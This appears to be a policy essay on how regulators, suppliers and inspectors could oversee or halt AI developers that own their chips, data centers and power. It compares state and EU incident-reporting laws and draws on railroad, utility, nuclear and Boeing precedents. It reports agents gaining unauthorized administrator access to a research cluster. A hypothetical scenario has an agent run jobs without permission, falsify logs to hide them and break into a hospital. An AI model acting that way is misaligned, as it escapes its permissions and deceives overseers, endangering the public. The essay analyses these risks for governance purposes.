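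Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the broader picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organizations adopt it, and expect adoption to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect people to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

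The usual reply is that a company building robot factories from scratch doesn't have to wait for millions of other firms to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about adoption, so the very rapid rise in AI's abilities since their essay appeared is a weaker answer to it than it seems. Adoption in physical work has so far gone much as they would expect, with humanoid robots still mostly in testing. The objections make a closed loop within the next few years very unlikely, but they don't show that it is impossible. Even if Davidson and Hadshar are wrong by a factor of five about the doubling time, they could still be right that suppliers eventually lose their leverage.

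### Where integration matters most

When a developer wants to stop its system and can, integration makes almost no difference. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind. OpenAI stopped its tests, isolated the model's files and delayed other training runs, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble. Neither needed a supplier to cut anything off, though both would have benefited from noticing the problem sooner.

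A developer that has lost control of a system needs a shutoff switch that the system cannot reach. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI could still shut down their tests, but a more capable system with the same access might have blocked the attempt. In that case, a hosting company or utility with separate controls would be valuable. An integrated developer can get most of the same protection from a manual breaker, provided it installs one and staff can get to it. Neither kind of switch would stop copies of the system that are running elsewhere.

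Integration matters most when outsiders want a system stopped and the developer refuses. If the developer rents its data center and takes power from the grid, the hosting company could stop the system within minutes of a court or government order, and the utility and fuel distributors could stop it in about two days. If the developer owns the data center and generates its own solar power, it doesn't depend on any of these companies. Its remaining suppliers make chips and spare parts, and if they withdrew, the system would take years to lose half its capacity.

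By this measure, the public loses little when a developer designs its own chips, because chip sellers could never have stopped a running system quickly. It loses far more when the developer owns the data center. The effect of on-site power depends on the fuel. If a developer runs its own data center on its own gas turbines, the remaining supplier that could stop the system fastest is the pipeline company, which sees even less of what the machines are doing than a utility does.

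## Laws that bind the developer directly

Lawmakers can place duties directly on a developer, and those duties still apply if it designs its own chips or buys its own generators. A pipeline company or chip seller can act only on the part of the developer's business that it supplies. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that place such duties on developers of the most capable models. Their common weakness is that the developer writes the reports these laws require, so a regulator needs some other way to check them.

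New York's RAISE Act does not bind anyone until January 1, 2027. The other two laws already apply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
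| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Models used only inside the company | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Largely follows California | Mostly outside the rules |
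| Power to inspect | None | No audits | Can demand documents and access to the model |
| Power to order a halt | None | None | Can take a model off the EU market |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on serious risks | None in the act; general state labor law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

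California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a developer inside a larger group, such as xAI inside SpaceX, isn't exempt just because its own sales are low.

### Which events count

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. They include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and tampering with or theft of a model that has the same result. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

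Only the fourth kind of incident requires no physical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute covers only deception that occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges first whether an event meets that standard. A model that exceeds its permissions without hurting or deceiving anyone falls outside all four definitions. The July intrusion into Hugging Face might also have fallen outside them.

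New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned some key definitions with California's. The deadline therefore applies to a similarly narrow set of events. Both states' deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its 2026 incidents, so the 12-day difference between the deadlines would have mattered little.

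The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. The act's code of practice gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the act in another way.

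### Models that never leave the company

A developer might use its most capable model only for its own research. California is ahead of the EU in addressing this. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, although a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack.

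The state keeps these documents confidential and exempts them from its public records law. Developers may fear that publication would expose security weaknesses, and confidentiality probably makes them more candid. But outside researchers can't compare the summaries with what they know from permits, satellite images or former employees.

The EU AI Act's rules for models apply to those that a provider places on the market. The act's preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, if these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. It is unclear how much of this applies to a model that the developer never intends to release.

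### Checking a report and ordering a halt

California's Office of Emergency Services can't enter a data center or test a model. The state's attorney general can subpoena records during an investigation and sue for penalties, including over false statements about catastrophic risk. Anyone can report an incident to the office, so it doesn't have to rely solely on developers for information.

New York could end up with a more active regulator. Its new office will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act left out the third-party audits included in earlier drafts. Negotiators also removed a proposed ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable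 risk of critical harm, which was the closest either state came to a power to stop a model's deployment.

The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can do this without the developer's consent, but someone at the company has to provide the access. If the company refuses, the penalty is a fine. The Commission can't send inspectors into a data center in Texas.

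For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.002 percent of that revenue, and the company would probably pay more than that in legal fees to contest it.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. This is a strong threat against a commercial product, but the model could keep running on the developer's own machines in the United States.

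### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows what happened can contradict a false report without the developer's permission. SB 53 gives special protections to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

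This part of the law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or private evaluators. A researcher in Tomek Korbak's position, in a dispute with OpenAI over what he told the evaluator METR, could not count on it. Nor could a technician who noticed something odd in a server hall, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

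New York relies on its general labor law, which protects workers who report activities they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors as well as employees. US senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not seem to have passed.

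### Federal law and preemption

No federal statute appears to impose similar duties on developers. The federal government has mostly tried to limit state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and no court seems to have blocked either act.

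Congress could still preempt the state laws by overriding them with federal law. If it did so without creating federal duties, the EU would be the only one of the three authorities that could still require developers to report. Even without preemption, New York's new office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that liability alone gives companies the right incentives. Courts usually award damages after someone has suffered harm, so liability could do little to halt a system that is still running.

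The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the administration is considering giving it legal force.

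### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with offices in California and New York runs an unreleased model on its own chips, powered by its own generators. At 9 a.m. on January 11, 2027, engineers discover that an AI agent based on this model has been running jobs for three days on a cluster it had no permission to use. The developer's legal duties depend on what else the agent did.

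| What the agent did | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cluster openly | No prompt report; perhaps a mention in the next risk summary | Probably the same | Probably nothing |
| Also falsified logs to hide the jobs | Report by January 26, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report by 9 a.m. on January 14, on a similar condition | Probably nothing |
| Also broke into a hospital's systems, and a patient died | Report by January 26, or within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Report by 9 a.m. on January 14 | Possibly a report within 10 days, if the hospital is in the EU |

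In the first case, outsiders might learn nothing for months. In the second, California's Office of Emergency Services could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The attorney general could subpoena the logs, but the agent falsified them. Neither state could use its AI law to order the developer to shut the model down, so officials would have to rely on a court or on a governor's general emergency powers.

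Suppose the developer reports that it stopped the agent on January 11. If it rented the cluster, investigators could ask the hosting company when the jobs ended. Because it owns the cluster, they would have to trust its records or find an employee willing to contradict them. Laws that bind the developer directly still apply when it owns its infrastructure, but regulators lose some of the evidence they need to enforce those laws.

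### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

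*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and "embedded evaluators", who are independent experts with roughly the access of an employee. It would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The law would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use. None of the three existing laws gives a regulator power over training or internal use.

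Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effects. He estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day waiting period as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain, and he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

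### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki's suggested measure for the common limits is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The pretraining loss is an average over a long test text:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

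If a model gave each correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity would be 8. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over the compute thresholds in the three laws because it still stops a developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a better guide than compute, but is not sure that it is the right one.

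Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from graded attempts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) relays evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

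Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by training less on the kind of text used in the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

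Independent evidence supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). A perplexity cap could then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. A real cap would also give developers a stronger reason to improve everything else.

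Perplexity is therefore more useful as one of several measures. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Who could verify a limit on private machines

Each company still measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even on identical text, loss per token depends on how a model splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models a score of 0.5.

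A verifier would need a secret test text, a way to run the pretrained model on it, and proof that the developer's final model came from that pretrained model. A signed statement from the developer's own chips would not be enough if the developer also held the signing keys.

A waiting period would instead require the date when training ended and a record of every internal use of the model since then. A limit on compute for AI research, which Lifland prefers, would require records of what each group of chips was used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures are closer to what such limits would regulate, but they all come from the company's internal records.

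Suppliers could not fill the gap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can track pretraining through its use of compute and energy. But a developer that postpones a training run can use the same chips to answer queries or run experiments, so its electricity use might not change.

The remaining source of oversight is people with access to the developer's systems. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published figures. The website that carries Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also announces a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. A company that grants evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026)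 questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

A government agency with a legal right of access would be harder to remove. The EU's AI Office comes closest, at least for models on the European market. An American agency would need a new statute like the one Amodei outlines. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Even after a valid order to stop a model, someone would have to confirm that the developer had complied. If the developer owns and powers the machines itself, an inspector would need to see both the job records and the circuit breakers.

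## Separation, competition law and resident inspection

Lawmakers who want independent oversight of a developer that owns its machines could ban it from owning them, make the division that runs them independent of the rest of the company, or station government inspectors inside the company. The United States has tried all three in other industries.

### The commodities clause

By 1900 a handful of railroads controlled about 90 percent of US anthracite, a hard coal, and owned the tracks that rival mines depended on. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recounts in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that the railroads would not give independent coal companies enough cars. In 1906 Congress responded with the commodities clause. It barred a railroad from carrying across state lines any goods that it had mined, made or owned, or in which it had any interest,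 "direct or indirect". Oil and gas companies got pipelines left out of the clause, and several senators won an exemption for timber.

The railroads soon found ways around it. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could haul coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before moving it, and that owning shares in a genuine coal company did not count as an interest in the coal. The ruling "Opens a Big Hole in the Law", according to the headline of a newspaper report, *Railroads Cannot Haul Coal to Market from Their Own Coal Mines*.

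Railroads could now move their mines into nominally separate companies. The president of one such coal company was also a vice president of the railroad. The company shared the railroad's offices and some of its directors, and in effect could do business with nobody else. The Court rejected this arrangement in 1915 because the two companies were not dealing at arm's length. But in 1936 the Court let a railroad owned by US Steel carry the products of US Steel's other subsidiaries, and another government suit over the same gap in the law failed in 1948.

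Enforcement was also confused. The notes to LeDuc's *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause* (1965) show that the Interstate Commerce Commission considered enforcement the Justice Department's job, while a federal court said the main duty was the commission's. The clause broke up some companies, but slowly. In 1923, 17 years after the law passed, a court approved the Lehigh Valley Railroad's plan to separate from its coal business. The cost fell partly on railroads that had bought coal lands because Pennsylvania and other states encouraged them to.

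### The 1935 holding company act

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 reorganized the US utility industry. A holding company controls other companies by owning their voting shares. Thirteen groups controlled three quarters of the privately owned industry by 1932, often through several layers of companies. If voting shares make up 20 percent of each company's capital, an owner needs only half of those shares, or 10 percent of the capital, to control a company. With three layers, the owner at the top controls the utility with 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of its capital.

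State commissions regulated the local utility, but its parent holding company was often in another state and could charge it inflated prices for services. Staats (1977) writes in *The Force of the Public Utility Holding Act Has Been Greatly Reduced* that the holding companies' distant headquarters and political influence obstructed state regulation. This is the closest historical parallel to an AI developer that supplies itself, because the regulator could see the utility but not the transactions that mattered.

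The act limited most large holding companies to one connected utility system and closely related businesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced the act and, according to *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006), reduced the number of registered holding companies from 214 to 25 between 1935 and 1955. The number of utilities they controlled fell from 922 to 171.

More than a hundred companies challenged the act in 13 federal courts, and the Supreme Court did not uphold even its registration rules until 1938, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. Exemptions later weakened the act more than the lawsuits had. Staats, head of Congress's audit office, found in 1977 that the SEC was regulating only 14 of slightly more than 100 holding company systems. The SEC's staff for this work had fallen from 234 in the 1940s to between 15 and 20.

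Melnyk and Lamb, law-firm partners who welcomed the repeal, report a widespread belief that the act discouraged investment in utilities. SEC staff had come to a similar view. The SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) recommended repeal because of the act's costs, but also recommended that regulators keep access to the companies' books. Congress kept this form of inspection when it gave up on separation. Its 2005 repeal gave federal and state energy regulators access to the books, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

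Neither law would have stopped most of what AI developers are doing now. The commodities clause exempted goods a railroad needed for its own operations, such as coal for its locomotives, and the 1935 act covered companies that generated electricity for sale. Developers design chips and install generators mainly for their own use. A separation law for AI would have to cover self-supply explicitly and, from the start, treat subsidiaries and companies with the same parent as a single company.

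### Independence inside one company

A milder rule lets a company keep both businesses but makes it run them separately. In 1996 FERC, the federal electricity regulator, told utilities that owned both power plants and transmission lines to separate the two functions and give rival generators equal access to the lines. A few years later, it found that this might not be enough to prevent discrimination, and encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional organizations such as PJM.

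Competition authorities have had similar trouble. According to the OECD, when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's regulator required it to keep the two companies' product teams separate and to protect rivals' confidential information. The regulator has since opened a case over possible breaches of its conditions. Khan notes that Comcast broke promises it made to win approval for its merger with NBC, and argues that such promises are hard to police because the company knows much more than the agency.

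For an AI developer, this approach might mean a data center division with its own directors and records and a duty to report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues similarly call for independent compute providers. The 1915 coal ruling offers a test of whether such a division is really independent: who its officers are, whether it shares directors with the research division, and who writes its contracts. But none of this would help much in a crisis if the chief executive could dismiss the division's head.

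### How competition authorities judge vertical deals

US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. In a vertical deal, where one company buys its supplier or customer, authorities mainly ask whether the merged company could cut rivals off from something they need and whether doing so would pay. Suppose a chip seller buys an AI developer and considers refusing to supply a rival developer:

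gain = rival's lost revenue × share that moves to the merged company × profit margin

loss = profit on the chips it no longer sells to the rival

If the rival loses $40 billion in revenue and 30 percent of that moves to the merged company at a 50 percent margin, the merged company gains $6 billion. Refusing to sell chips to the rival is then unprofitable if those sales would have earned $10 billion in profit. If 60 percent of the revenue moved, the gain would be $12 billion and refusing would be profitable.

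This concern helped end Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, which supplies processor designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022 after several authorities objected. Such cases are hard to win in court. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) points out that an agency must show before a deal closes that harm is likely, although the evidence may appear only afterward.

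A developer that buys a supplier its rivals don't need would probably pass this test, even if the supplier was the last outsider able to shut down the developer's models. The deal might count as beneficial because it would remove one company's markup. A lawyer could argue that safety is part of a product's quality, as some scholars argue about privacy. But the people harmed by a runaway system may never have been its customers, and an outside check can be lost even when competition hasn't weakened. Aguirre suggests that regulators may therefore need structural remedies of their own. He also warns that if slower AI development is safer, antitrust action that increases competition could make things worse.

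### Partnerships and the decisions of 2026

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the main US study of developers' ties to their suppliers. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. According to the FTC's announcement, the cloud companies received shares of revenue or equity and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights.

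Staff warned in their report that the partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing power and engineers and make it costly for a developer to change providers. They did not judge whether anyone broke the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The agency does not appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships.

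Other countries have mostly left such partnerships alone. British authorities decided that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic were not mergers under UK law, and German authorities reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. A US property case could bring more contracts under merger rules. The FTC argues that a contract between Zillow and Redfin amounted to an acquisition, and in May 2026 a judge let the case proceed (McDermott's *Global M&A trends*).

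No authority seems to have blocked a major developer's chip, energy or robotics deal in 2026, or attached conditions to one. Alphabet completed its purchase of the power developer Intersect less than three months after announcing it. The most relevant chip decision came in July, when a divided FTC cleared the quantum computing company IonQ to buy the chip manufacturer SkyWater despite concerns about vertical integration. Ferguson had voted for an order to reduce the risks, but agreed that suing would be "an imprudent use of the agency's resources", according to *IonQ-SkyWater deal cleared by split US FTC* (Brown, 2026). Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that US agencies are now watching deals in which a company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology instead of buying the startup.

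When a company builds for itself, competition authorities usually have no deal to review. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip without buying a chip company, and Anthropic is hiring its own chip engineers. The OECD reports that several authorities have begun to adopt powers to examine mergers below the usual size thresholds, but these powers still require a transaction. The law against monopolization covers a company's own conduct, but courts generally look for a market share above 50 percent, and the market for AI models is fairly competitive.

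The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes strong competition among developers of language models. Their number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. The brief still describes vertical integration as a threat to competition. It lists electricity generation and grid connections as possible sources of market power, and calls for competition authorities to coordinate with energy regulators. That coordination might let someone in government see the whole physical stack, though an agency would be looking for unfair treatment of rivals.

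### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island the next year. The NRC has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating site. They watch the control room, read logs, attend meetings and observe maintenance. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

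These inspectors are independent mainly because the NRC hires, pays and promotes them. The industry funds most of the agency's budget through fees, but a plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying one it dislikes. Inspectors also move to another site within about seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. The NRC can also shut a plant down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after receiving a report that operators had slept on duty.

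Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors on site had seen signs of the leak without understanding them. The NRC had also let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection by about six weeks.

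### Boeing's delegated certification

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check that new aircraft meet its rules. The agency used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them directly. Under a program that covered Boeing from 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, while the FAA office overseeing the company had roughly 45 people.

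During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing expanded a flight control program called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down. An early version moved the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. The final version moved it by up to 2.5 degrees, also worked at low speeds, and relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change or did not grasp its importance, and the agency had delegated much of the review to Boeing. Two planes crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, one in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people.

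A 2020 House Transportation Committee investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. They depended on Boeing for their careers, and their managers had deadlines to meet. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and barred companies from interfering with their work. The FAA still delegates the work because it doesn't have enough engineers to replace them. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 planes.

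An AI inspectorate could easily end up relying on company employees to do its checking, as in Boeing's arrangement. Developers pay researchers far more than a government agency can, and they understand their own models best, so an understaffed agency would be tempted to delegate the work to them. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to host would be more independent than Boeing's engineers because other organizations employ them. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, whereas a nuclear plant cannot remove its resident inspectors.

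The job would also differ from a nuclear inspector's because a model, unlike a reactor, can run at a dozen sites at once. An AI inspector would probably spend most days with the teams that run the clusters, with access to job records, safety test results and alerts from monitoring software. The inspector could occasionally visit data centers to confirm that the records cover all the machines. As at Davis-Besse, the inspector would also have to recognize warning signs.

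### The safety case for integration

Integration has some safety benefits. When fewer companies have access to a model, fewer people can steal or leak it. If each company with access had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such leak would be 9.6 percent with five companies and 4 percent with two. Aguirre adds that integrated companies "arguably" invest more in safety, but he offers little evidence.

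Handovers between companies create other risks. A chip designer might not tell a data center operator about a flaw, or each might assume that the other is watching for intrusions. After an accident, separate companies can blame one another in a way that a single owner cannot. A developer with its own chips also depends less on Nvidia, which could use its position to favor some customers for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

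These are good reasons not to break up developers merely because they are integrated. External oversight is still needed, because having a single accountable owner helps the public only if outsiders can find out what that owner did.

### Cost, speed, authority and information

| | Ban on ownership | Independent division | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High: forced sales, lost efficiency, more outsiders with access to models | Moderate: duplicate managers and systems, constant supervision | Low in money, but needs scarce experts |
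| Speed | Slow: about 17 years in both precedents | Perhaps one to three years | Perhaps a year or two after a law passes |
| Legal authority | New law | New law, or a condition of approving a merger | New law, probably with licenses or warrants |
| What outsiders would learn about an AI system | What a supplier sees: chips, power, hours of use | The same, plus job records if the division must report them | Which models are running, test results, incidents |
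| Who could stop the system | The outside owner | The division, if its managers defy the chief executive | The agency, if the law allows it |

The reorganization under the 1935 act was largely complete by 1952, 17 years later, according to the SEC. Even under the EU's quicker procedure, merger reviews that ended in a settlement averaged 11.9 months in 2025, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*.

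Inspectors would need a firm legal basis for entry. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. It has allowed exceptions for a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, but might not extend them to AI. Nuclear plant operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licenses, so licensing the largest AI clusters would probably be the safest way to give inspectors a permanent right of entry.

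Inspection provides the most information for the money. Twenty inspectors at $1 million each per year, including support staff and equipment, would cost a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue 0.04 percent of that revenue. But inspectors can't shut off power that the developer controls unless the law gives their agency that authority and they can reach the switch.

Separation makes most sense for data centers, whose operators can stop a system far sooner than chip sellers can. A law could let developers design chips and own generators but require an independent company to operate their largest clusters. Google and Meta would then have to give outsiders control of machines they now run themselves, and more people would have a chance to steal their models. Lawmakers who think theft is the greater danger might prefer to leave the machines with the developer and give a resident inspector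 a separate switch to shut them down.
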